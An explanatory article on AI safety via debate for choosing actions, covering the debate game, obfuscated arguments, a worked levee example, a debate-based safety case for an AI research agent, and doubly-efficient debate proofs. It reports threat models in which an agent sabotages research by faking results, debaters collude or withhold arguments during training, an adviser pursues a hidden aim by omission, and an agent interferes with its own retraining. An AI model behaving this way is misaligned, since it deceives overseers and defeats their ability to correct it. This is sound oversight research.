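# AI safety via debate for choosing actions rather than answering factual questions

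## The debate game and how choosing differs from answering

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. Two systems argue against each other in front of a judge, normally a person, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from a limit of training on human approval. Someone who could not make a robot do a backflip can still judge whether a backflip looks right, but on harder tasks an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system, as able as the first, could point out the flaw. Researchers call the general problem of checking such work scalable oversight, and debate is one of several proposed solutions.

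Most experiments on debate have used questions with a correct answer. People also want help deciding what to do, and it is less clear how debate would help with that.

### The rules, and why honesty might win

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
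4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The last step makes the game zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to use in the reward, so the two systems could collude on a consistent pair of lies. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater chooses its own side. The two can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the system can just give its opening answer without a debate.

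The case for the method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar must defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only needs to refute one part. If the claim is right, lying loses against a good opponent, and training should push both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing theirs alone, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They did not claim to have shown this for human judges, and they say that whether the central claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

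Debate can fail in a known way, through what researchers call an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes, who ran practice debates between people at OpenAI, described the problem in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. A dishonest debater makes a string of confusing claims about, say, physics. The honest debater knows there must be a mistake but cannot find it, so has nothing to show the judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe this as a major obstacle for the theory. They give rules under which honesty is again each side's best strategy, provided the question can be split into sub-questions so that small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole.

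### Alaska or Bali

In the standard example of the game, someone asks where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge cannot go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time, and the judge now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

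Four statements don't cover everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. Bali also has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, it is currently February, and Hawaii is warm and needs no passport. All the possible points and the chains of replies to them form a tree far too large to show to anyone, so the debate follows a single path through it. That path can stand for the tree because opponents chose it. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, the judge has some reason to think the weaker ones would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which move was better. An odd consequence of the rule is that if Alice gives up on Alaska halfway and proposes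 Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination of all, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

Barnes told Filan that a debate transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the loser was raising the relevant criticisms. If the loser was a weak debater, the judge learns little about the branches of the argument that neither side explored.

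The holiday example is phrased as a question, but Alice and Bob respond by proposing actions. Irving and colleagues refer to a "question or proposed action" from their abstract onwards. Another of their sample questions is whether to interview a job applicant, and they suggest one debate per action for a robot that acts step by step. So the proposal included choices of action from the start, although the holiday example makes choosing an action look more like answering a factual question than it is.

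A debate follows a single line of argument, which can be enough to refute a proof because one false step makes it fail. Choosing a holiday requires the judge to weigh several considerations against each other, since a place with a drawback may still be the best option. Irving and colleagues worry about this, and suggest that one debater could state a summary of how the evidence adds up, which the other debater may attack at any point. They think this works when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) retells the holiday debate with a larger part of the argument tree. Several of the moves are claims about how much a consideration matters, such as that the longer flight is insignificant compared with the length of the trip, or that "there are no larger considerations". These claims are harder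 to look up than the processing time for a passport. Alice could also argue that the two places are too dissimilar to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes incomparable.

### What counts as a right answer

To test whether debate helps judges, experimenters need ground truth, a correct answer that they know and the judge does not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used answers from a reading test. People debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, with one debater arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as verbatim, so the judge had some evidence that could not be made up. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time.

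That number means little without a comparison, and the usual one is consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge with no opponent. Experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Judges of human consultants were right 74% of the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy. Requiring consultants to argue for false answers deliberately makes the judge's task harder, to represent the worst an untrustworthy adviser might do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops this requirement, so its consultants have no critic but aren't forced to argue for false answers. Judges may also know the answer beforehand, in which case a good score doesn't show that the debate helped. The experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)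 therefore begins by asking judges what they already believe.

All of this assumes there is an answer to score against. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since researchers would train directly on such a source if they had one. But this also means nobody can measure whether the debate reached the right result. The paper recommends starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and working up from there. How far this approach can go depends on what people are debating.

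*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) contrasts debates where it is easy to see who won, such as those over a system of equations or a game of Go, with debates where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer, such as those over which restaurant to visit or which of two immigration policies does more good. The paper's mathematical model gives every answer a distance from the truth. For the restaurant, the distance could be how dissatisfied the diner would be there, and the judge may run a check, such as comparing two menus. Using a single distance makes proofs easier, but it combines what is on the menu tonight, how the meal will turn out and what the diner likes, which a judge has to assess in different ways.

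### Facts, forecasts and values

Take a town on a river with an old levee, an earth bank that keeps floods out of a low-lying neighbourhood of eighty houses. The town can afford one of two plans: raise the levee, or buy out the owners of the eighty houses and let the land flood. Alice argues for the levee and Bob for the buyout, and the judge is a member of the town council. (The town and its numbers are invented.) They might dispute claims like these:

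| Disputed claim | Kind | When the judge can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The levee has sunk half a metre below its design height | Present fact | During the debate, from a survey |
| Sixty of the eighty owners have signed letters offering to sell | Present fact | During the debate, from the letters |
| The river will rise above the present levee within thirty years | Forecast | Later, from the river gauge, whichever plan the town adopts |
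| If the town raises the levee, builders will put new houses behind it | Forecast | Later, and only if the town raises the levee |
| If the town buys the houses, most of the families will move away | Forecast | Later, and only if the town buys the houses |
| Raising the levee will save more lives than the buyout | Forecast comparing both plans | Never directly, since the town sees only one plan carried out |
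| Keeping the neighbourhood together is worth a somewhat higher risk of drowning | Value | No agreed check |
| Today's taxpayers owe as much to future residents as to present ones | Value | No agreed check |

The debate game, as its inventors described it, suits questions about present facts. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, describes debaters who narrow a large disagreement to simpler and simpler factual disputes until the judge can settle one directly. If Alice says the levee is sound and Bob says it has sunk, the argument can end at a surveyor's reading, much as the story debates ended at a quotation, but someone has to supply that reading. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

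A forecast is harder to check than the hidden coin because the debaters have not seen the outcome either. They may know more than the judge about the relevant evidence, such as past floods, the soil under the bank, and what happened in other towns. The judge can check that evidence during the debate and still be left with a probability that no one there can confirm. Waiting may not settle the question either. If Alice puts the chance of a breach at one in a hundred each year, ten years without one would fit her forecast, but would also be quite likely if the true chance were three in a hundred. The town will also never find out what would have happened under the plan it rejected.

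Forecasts also change what counts as a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) notes that a debater who defends a false proposition is lying only if she believes it to be false. If Alice believes the raised levee has a 30% chance of failing but says 5%, she is lying even if the levee holds. If she does believe 5%, she has not lied, even if it fails. To catch her in a lie, Bob has to show during the debate that her number does not fit the evidence, or someone has to compare many of her forecasts with what happened.

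With values the trouble starts earlier, because it is not obvious what would refute a claim about them. This problem is hard to see in the holiday example because the judge is the traveller. In the 2019 retelling, one debater says "You prefer too hot to too cold", and the judge can check that claim against their own tastes. The council member judging the levee debate can do the same, but will learn only what one council member prefers. A poll could establish how many residents currently want to keep the neighbourhood together, but not how much risk of drowning the town should accept in order to do it.

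*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects disagreement over values and uncertainty about predictions to persist even after people have reflected for as long as they like. In such cases, it suggests that an AI system choose something reasonable on every view, or hold off while people deliberate further. It acknowledges that a driver whose brakes have failed can't wait and has to steer one way or the other. The town council can put its decision off for a year, but the old levee would then face another flood season, so waiting is a third plan whose results also have to be forecast.

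The sorting is rougher than it looks in the table. Values are entangled with facts, as the same essay says, and ordinary judgements of better or worse contain both. "The levee is unsafe" combines how far the bank has sunk, how likely it is to fail and how much danger is too much. A good opponent can separate these by asking which the speaker means, and this may be one of the more useful things debate does for a decision. The judge then has a surveyor's reading, a probability and a judgement about acceptable risk, and only the reading can be settled immediately.

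Researchers have mostly worked on factual or nearly factual questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how an AI company might argue that a system trained by debate is safe to use for AI research. They limit the argument to conceptual and empirical questions, excluding those that involve value judgements. Even within that limit, they worry that "research taste and plans may be hard to defend deductively." *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports training on mathematics and cautions that results may differ on tasks with value judgements or ambiguous correctness.

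## Proposals for letting AI systems debate actions

A traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali needs only one answer, but other tasks require a long series of actions, and the system cannot choose each action until it has seen the result of the previous one. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested holding a separate debate for each action. They described the idea in only a few lines and left it to later work. An experiment on sepsis treatment has since tried a version of it.

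### One debate per action

Suppose the town in the levee example has decided to raise the bank and wants an AI system to manage the work. The job takes 200 actions, such as ordering soil tests, choosing a contractor and closing a road. Before each action, Alice and Bob propose different actions and debate them, and the judge decides who gave more true and useful information about what to do next. The system then acts and observes the result, and the next debate starts from there.

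Each debate is a separate game with its own winner. Debaters may remember earlier debates and use what they learned. Irving and colleagues argue that this does not change the best way to play, because in a zero-sum game any deal across debates that helps one debater must hurt the other.

Here too, the trained system can skip the debate, although it could also simulate one privately to improve its choice. People would not have time to judge every debate during training, so Irving and colleagues would train another model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most debates. They expect this model to need less data than the debaters because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers can check the model by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates.

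To see roughly what this costs, assume that a debate consists of two proposed actions and six further statements, that a person needs five minutes to judge it, and that the system trains on 1,000 practice projects. (These figures are invented too.)

| | One project of 200 actions | 1,000 practice projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debates | 200 | 200,000 |
| Proposals and statements from the debaters | 1,600 | 1.6 million |
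| Human judging time, if people judge every debate | 16 hours 40 minutes | About 16,700 hours |
| Human judging time, if people judge one debate in 50 | 20 minutes | About 330 hours |

One person would need about ten years of full-time work to judge every training debate, but only about eight weeks if the model judges 49 out of every 50. When the system manages the real project, it produces 200 actions with no judging. The saving is only worthwhile if the model judges much as a person would, and two debaters who train against it for 196,000 debates have many chances to find arguments that sway the model but would not sway a human judge.

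If someone can write the whole plan down beforehand, the debaters can treat it as a single long answer. Irving and colleagues describe this for a 100-page report. Both debaters fix their full answers at the start and then show the judge small parts of either one. Alice might reveal only step 140 of Bob's plan, where the builders open the old bank before the new one is finished, and point out that this falls in flood season. She can thus warn the judge about a dangerous plan without the judge having to read the other 199 steps. This takes one debate instead of the step-by-step method's 200, but the debaters cannot adapt a plan fixed in advance to the results of the soil tests.

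### Playing on as an argument

Part of the case for debating actions comes from Go. A weak player shown a move by AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, cannot tell whether the move is good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, uses almost the same example to explain why people will need help with oversight. Irving and colleagues suggest asking a second copy of AlphaZero for its best reply, then asking the first copy for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends. This continuation serves as the argument for the move, and even a novice can judge it because the rules of Go determine who won.

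This works because everyone agrees on what each move does. A stone goes on an empty point and the rules determine which stones come off, so neither player can lie about the consequences. An amateur can check that each move is legal and then count the score without following the game as a whole. The players can also put the stones back and try another line. They don't need to explain their moves, which matters because a strong player may be unable to put the reason for a move into words. Shah and colleagues expect some AI systems to act on such reasons, learned from patterns in large amounts of data, and they say oversight should take these reasons into account even when nobody can make them explicit. Go provides a way to do this that an argument in words lacks.

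Go players can make moves and replay a game, but the town cannot replay the river. Alice and Bob can therefore only offer forecasts, and each can deny the other's. Chance makes this worse, because a debater could describe a chain of events that are each plausible but almost never all happen together.

The town's decision also has no final score to settle it, as a game of Go does. Suppose both debaters agree that the levee would save the neighbourhood and that the buyout would save two more lives over fifty years. The judge still has to decide how much each outcome is worth. The fifty-year period is itself a choice, since the comparison might come out differently over ten years or a hundred.

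Irving and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem of time. If a debate about a game has room for only 100 moves, Alice may claim that the game will take too long to resolve. She and Bob then test her claim by playing, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob can't win within the limit, Alice has justified saying that she doesn't know the outcome. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit that they don't know and can defend the admission. In the levee debate, Alice could argue that nobody can forecast house-building thirty years ahead, but she would have to defend that with evidence about other towns, since she has no game to play out.

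Copying Go's scoring could also do some harm. In Go, only winning counts, so a player who is behind starts risky fights that lower the expected score but raise the chance of winning. Irving and colleagues think a losing debater might gamble in the same way with misleading arguments. They suggest letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1, and Bob the opposite, so that a gamble that is bad on average loses points on average. A graded score would also suit decisions better, since the town cares how much better one plan is than another.

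### A safety case for an AI researcher

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked out in far more detail what debating actions could achieve. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It is a sketch because some of the evidence it needs does not exist yet. It addresses the danger that an AI agent sabotages the research it does for an AI company, for instance by faking results.

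The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question and let it work for a fixed time, such as twelve hours, which might replace one or two weeks of human work. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. During the work, debaters argue over each action, and the judge, usually a model that simulates human judgement, answers a question such as "is this the right next action for answering this research question?" These debates continue while the agent is in use, and developers keep training it on the verdicts, whereas in the 2018 proposal the debates could stop after training. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

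The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, so neither could do much better by arguing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. An agent that makes so few mistakes cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

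Nobody can yet establish that training has reached an equilibrium. A debater might avoid trying a good argument during training so that training never reinforces it, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out. The claim about mistakes relies on a hypothetical and infeasible procedure in which a judge assesses every branch of the argument tree. The hope is that this procedure would reach the truth and that real debates approximate it.

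Buhl and colleagues link honest answers to safe conduct by defining honesty as giving correct answers and treating each choice of action as a question with a correct answer. An agent that answers these questions correctly 99% of the time then acts rightly 99% of the time. They assume the agent uses every mistake in the remaining 1% to do as much harm as it can, so safety depends on there being too few mistakes to do serious damage. Over 200 actions, an error rate of 1% gives two bad actions on average, so an agent that needs ten to sabotage a paper will normally fall well short. But the argument fails if one bad action is enough, because the chance of at least one error in 200 actions is about 87% when errors are independent.

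An agent with an average error rate of 1% could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, so a low average alone does not limit the harm from a single run. The number of errors also depends on what counts as an action, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question. At the same 1% rate, an agent that runs 200 experiments by typing 5,000 commands makes two errors if the debaters argue over experiments and fifty if they argue over commands. Buhl and colleagues also leave open how much honest question-answering contributes to good conduct.

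Buhl and colleagues chose AI research as the setting because their argument requires single errors to be tolerable. In that setting, the agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre, unless it escapes. The formal condition, which comes from Christiano, is that the most harm one decision could do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. A poor caching rule in research software easily meets this condition, but opening a floodgate at the wrong moment does not, and retraining the system afterwards would not help the people downstream. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in settings like the floodgate. They suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which they think would reduce the risk without removing it.

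The argument would be hard to make without excluding value judgements, because an error rate is meaningful only for questions that have correct answers. It also needs human judges whose mistakes are mostly random, because random mistakes average out during training, whereas a model learns from systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional bias to be less common in AI research than elsewhere, though they still expect ordinary errors of reasoning.

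Readers of the forum version, which UK AISI published, doubted that the setting would stay narrow. One pointed out that the most important questions people will want to ask, such as whether to deploy the next AI system or adopt some form of governance, require forecasting a world that contains the AI system itself. This reader could not see how a debate would come close to proving an answer. One of the safety case's authors conceded in the same discussion that the claim about tolerable errors was its weakest part, because the agent might persuade people to abandon the precautions or might interfere with its own retraining.

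### Leaving the values to people

A town council can't exclude value judgements when choosing a plan, but it could let AI systems debate what would happen under each plan while it decides for itself what matters. Two published proposals partly adopt this arrangement.

*The Open Agency Model*, by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, divides decision-making among many AI systems. People supply a goal as a prompt. Several generative models propose different plans, separate critics compare and evaluate them to inform the choice, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules. Most of the plans are discarded. People's values shape both the goal and the choice of plan. Two critics could compare plans by debating which one better meets the goal and where each would go wrong.

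The division affects what the critics can argue about. Drexler would let models exchange messages that no person can interpret while they work out a proposal, because the resulting plan must name concrete actions for other systems to carry out, and people have some chance of understanding those. A critic could then attack what the plan would do, but might be unable to examine the reasoning behind it. A commenter on the open agency model argued that dividing the work does not by itself keep the goals under human control, since corporations and totalitarian regimes also divide work among many parts and their goals are notoriously hard to change.

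Shah and colleagues want a person's verdict on an AI system's output to be as good as it would be if the person understood all the system's reasons and could reflect without limit. Debate is their main method for achieving this. Their clearest example is a contract of several thousand pages. Checking it would take expert lawyers a very long time, but a second AI system can flag a few lines as faulty, and a person can quickly decide whether those lines defeat the client's purpose. They keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring to uphold human values, but leave open what form that involvement should take. They say people may delegate some judgements as their trust grows.

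The division of work is less clear in their most ambitious example, in which AI systems debate the best design for a carbon-capture technology and expert scientists pick the most promising one. The scientists are well placed to judge whether the chemistry works. But choosing a design may also mean trading cost against the risk of a leak, or land in one region against jobs in another, and scientists have no special authority on those tradeoffs. Shah and colleagues also warn that a person given a persuasive explanation may come to defer to the AI system every time, in which case the person no longer contributes any values.

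In the levee example, a stricter division might have Alice and Bob debate only the chance of a breach, the cost, and how many families would move away. A judge would settle on a forecast for each, and the council would weigh the forecasts, so it would never have to pick the better debater on a question of value. But someone has to choose which forecasts to ask for. If nobody asks how many children would change schools, the council can't weigh that effect, and a debater who wants the levee has a reason to leave it out. Bob can object to the omission, but whether he is right depends partly on what the council cares about.

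### Whether good steps make a good plan

Debates about single actions can miss problems with the combined result. For example, a town could get 200 sensible verdicts on decisions about a levee and still end up with a bad one. Shah and colleagues aim for good feedback on one output at a time, and the judge in the safety case mostly rules on the next action.

If a judge with settled values could rate every action by all its consequences, choosing the best action 200 times would, in principle, give the best course available. But each debate would then be about the whole of the remaining project, so splitting the job into steps would barely reduce the judge's work. Judging only whether an action looks sensible now is easier, but a series of sensible actions can still produce a bad result. The system might accept twenty short delays, each for a good reason, and leave the levee half built when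 the river rises. By action 150, finishing the levee may well be better than abandoning it, even if the buyout was the better plan at the start.

A dishonest system could exploit the gap. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that individually harmless errors may be harmful together. They expect debates over the agent's actions to catch some of what a debate over the finished paper would miss, but think other methods may be necessary. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the same institute, gives the example of an AI adviser on experiments that makes only sound suggestions but consistently fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked. When many answers would earn about the same reward, the system can choose among them to serve a hidden aim.

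The proposed remedy is another zero-sum game. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some outputs as bad, and then Alice produces an output. If the rule allows her output, she wins. If it doesn't, Bob wins only if he can produce an allowed output that scores about as well. Suppose two equally good firms bid for every job on the levee and Alice always chooses the same one. Bob can pick a rule that labels any plan using that firm as bad, show an equally good plan that uses the other firm, and win. Alice therefore does best to vary her choices, which makes it hard for her to serve one hidden aim across many jobs.

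Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee is only that at least half of Alice's outputs will be good, and it assumes that every bad output has a good one close by with a similar score. Critics saw no way to raise half to nearly all. A defender of the proposal answered that in some settings it may be enough to prevent the bad outputs from serving the same goal, and suggested testing this by training a model to write code with security holes, then training it on the game to see whether the holes become as rare as they were originally. The game would not help with the half-built levee, though, because nobody there has a hidden aim and the judge approved each delay on its merits.

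## Proofs about debates over plans with uncertain consequences

Irving and colleagues based the hope that a single debate can substitute for a whole tree of arguments on complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that must finish quickly, gave the debaters unlimited computing power, and asked which problems this judge could decide from their debate.

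### Checking a long simulation

Working alone, the judge can decide only problems that a computer can solve quickly. If an AI system can propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can also decide problems like very large sudokus, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Adding an opponent who can reply lets the judge decide still more problems. If the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a turn limit.

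The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game. Alice and Bob take turns making statements, and Alice wins if the judge says yes at the end. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer to the problem is yes, and Bob has one if it is no. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, found that for essentially the same class of problems the judge needs to read only part of the exchange, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

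Simulating a process step by step is also in PSPACE, and it is the case closest to planning. Suppose a computer model of a river calculates the water level hour by hour for 262,144 hours, which is just under thirty years. The model involves no chance, so the same starting state always leads to the same end. Alice claims to know the final state, and the judge has time to calculate only one hour. The debate goes like this:

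1. Alice states what the river looks like at the end and at the halfway point.
2. Bob says which half contains an error.
3. Alice states the midpoint of that half, and Bob again picks a half.
4. After 18 rounds they disagree about a single hour, and the judge calculates it.

If Alice's final state is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, so Bob can always pick a half that does. If she has told the truth throughout, any half he picks will be correct. The same method can settle how many prime numbers there are below a million. Alice gives a count for each half of the range, Bob disputes one, and they keep halving the disputed range until the judge only has to check whether one number is prime.

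Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies. They don't expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE, and a human judge is not an algorithm. They take the theorem to suggest that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve, at least in principle.

### Choosing the luck

The halving method fails when the simulation includes chance, because a dishonest debater can choose the noise in each step. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

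In a construction job with 20 stages, each stage might have a 90% chance of finishing on time, regardless of what happened before. Alice presents a schedule in which no stage is late, and Bob has to say which half is wrong. Neither half is obviously false, because ten stages in a row finish on time about 35% of the time. If they keep halving the schedule, they reach a single stage that Alice says will be on time, and the judge finds that it is on time in nine cases out of ten. Each stage is likely to finish on time, as Alice says, but the probability that all 20 do is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so she has misled the judge about the whole job.

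Bob can't win just by multiplying the probabilities and pointing to the 12%, because every complete history of the job is unlikely. The history in which only stage seven is late has a probability of about 1.4%, and the history with no delays is more likely than any other. The history with no delays is misleading because the judge wants to know whether the job will be late, and the probability of that is 88%.

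Irving and colleagues considered three solutions but left the problem open. The debaters could fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, which makes the simulation deterministic again. For 20 stages that would be easy, but in a chaotic system such as the weather, the debaters would have to learn exactly how one particular set of random numbers plays out, which is probably impossible in practice. Bob could also look for a quantity with a suspicious value. If Alice's schedule had 200 stages and no delays, he could point to the lack of delays, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times. With 20 stages, a lack of delays is only weak evidence against her. Finally, Bob could present another plausible history in which three stages are late, to show that one history isn't enough to answer the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same when Alice's example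 is fair.

Elsewhere in the same paper, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. The later solution builds on a similar idea.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) provided the solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In a doubly-efficient debate, the judge does little work, and the honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem being debated, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The 2018 theorem had assumed that both debaters could compute anything.

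The proofs treat human judgement as a black box that anyone can question but nobody can write out as a program. This rules out some famous methods for a single untrusted system to prove its answer to a fast judge, because those methods need the exact code of the computation. Debate still works because the two systems compete. During training, debaters predict how people would answer, and only the judge's questions go to actual people. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the number of those questions can stay constant however much computation the original problem takes.

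When there is no chance involved, the rules are simple. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step alone. With chance, Alice claims that the answer to some question is yes with probability at least two thirds, and Bob disputes it. In the construction example, the question is whether all 20 stages will finish on time. They go through the stages in order:

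1. Alice states the probability that the stage finishes on time, given what has happened so far.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop anything before the decimal point.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the stage counts as on time. Otherwise it counts as late.
4. Bob may challenge Alice's probability, which ends the debate. The judge samples that stage many times, and Alice wins if the share of samples that finish on time is close enough to her number.
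5. If Bob never makes a challenge, the simulated job decides the winner.

Suppose the copies supply 0.7 and 0.6. The sum is 1.3, which becomes 0.3. This is below 0.9, so a stage with a stated probability of 0.9 is on time. Alice can no longer choose the result, and neither can Bob, because the result is random if either number is random and independent of the other. If Alice states 0.9 for each stage, the simulated job finishes without a delay only 12% of the time. She could claim 0.98 per stage, which would raise that to 67%, but then Bob can challenge any stage and the judge will find that 0.98 is too high.

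The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time if the true probability of yes is at least two thirds, and that an honest Bob wins at least 60% of the time if it is at most one third. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes mistakes rarer. The theorem gives no guarantee for probabilities between one third and two thirds, so a council that wants to know whether a plan's chance of success is 45% or 55% would need a different version of the question.

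A companion project, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, checked this theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This makes a logical error unlikely, but Lean can't verify that people or plans behave as the theorem assumes.

### The price of one disputed step

Alice could still exaggerate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice. To limit the damage, the theorem assumes that small errors in the steps cause only limited errors in the result. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Let F be the probability that the whole computation ends in yes. Change the probabilities of the steps, none of them by more than δ, and call the new result F′. The computation is K-Lipschitz if, however the probabilities change,

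|F − F′| < K × δ.

A small K means the result is robust. The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives two examples from a survey of yes-or-no answers. The average answer hardly changes if a few probabilities are slightly off. But a single reply can change whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so tiny errors ruin that result.

For the construction job, the result changes most relative to δ when the probability of every stage rises from 0.9 to 1. This increase of 0.1 moves the result from 0.12 to 1, so K has to be about 8.8. To determine how closely the judge must check, the paper sets d to 150K, rounded up. The judge takes 192 × d² × ln 100 samples of the disputed step and rejects Alice's number if it is off by 1/(4d) or more.

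| | K = 1 | Construction job, K = 8.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d | 150 | 1,320 |
| Error at which Alice loses | 0.17 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
| Samples of one disputed stage | 19.9 million | 1.54 billion |

These numbers are far larger than the example needs, since about 200 samples would usually be enough to tell 0.9 from 0.98. The constants make the proof work for every computation that meets the condition. The Lean version uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. Even with better constants, the number of samples would grow with the square of K, so a plan twice as sensitive to small errors would need four times as many.

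The debaters do more work than the judge because each must estimate the probability at every stage. In the proof, the honest debater takes about 2.5 billion samples per stage, or 51 billion in total. These samples come from the debater's own predictions, so they require computing time but no human attention.

### Sampling a future that happens once

To apply this to a real plan, the judge needs something to sample. A computer simulation can run as often as the judge likes, with new random numbers each time. The proof then meets a planner's needs, at least for questions about the simulation. If Bob objects that the simulation ignores frozen ground, no number of runs will show whether he is right. The debaters would have to argue separately about the choice of simulation, and a person would have to judge that argument.

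The judge can also sample people's judgements repeatedly by asking many people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and who has a plan for combining the existing studies. One step leaves out studies with clear flaws in their methods. Alice leaves out a certain study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges her, human raters read the study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them find a clear flaw. Any number of raters can read the study because it already exists. In another version, Alice also writes the plan and argues for each part of it.

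The same procedure may measure the wrong thing when applied to a forecast. Suppose a stage has a 60% chance of finishing on time and every rater knows this. If the judge asks whether it will finish on time, all of them may say yes because that is more likely than not, and the judge would then record a probability of 100%. Asking whether 60% is a reasonable estimate avoids this mistake, but the answers still only show what the raters believe about the stage.

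Nobody can sample the stage, since it happens at most once. The nearest substitute is a record of similar jobs. If a town finds 40 such jobs, the share that finished on time will typically differ from the underlying rate by about five percentage points, which is too much to separate 0.9 from 0.95 reliably. That difference matters because the chance of a job with no delays is 12% at 0.9 per stage and 36% at 0.95. Alice and Bob could also argue about which of the 40 jobs were similar enough to count.

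The theorem can guarantee that a debate's result matches what people would conclude if they examined every step at length, but not that the plan would turn out as they expect. Someone has to wait for the outcome to find that out, which is how some of the payment schemes discussed later work. The guarantee also depends on people's judgement being right on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random disagreement between people but leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong about some of the questions.

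### When nobody can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out a complete argument that a person could check from beginning to end, which may be impractical for a large plan. Alice could instead give a few main claims and explain only the one that Bob disputes, as in the halving method, but that would let her hide a mistake that neither of them can find.

Alice claims that a job will stay within budget because each of the budget's 100 items will stay within its allowance. Bob knows from many similar jobs that at least one allowance is probably too low, but not which one. Under the rules, he must pick one item to dispute. If only one allowance is too low, he has a 1% chance of picking it. Alice may not know which one it is either, in which case questioning her won't help.

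This is an obfuscated argument, like those Barnes described from practice debates between people. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by giving Bob unlimited computing power, so he can always find the mistake. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest opponent far too long to refute.

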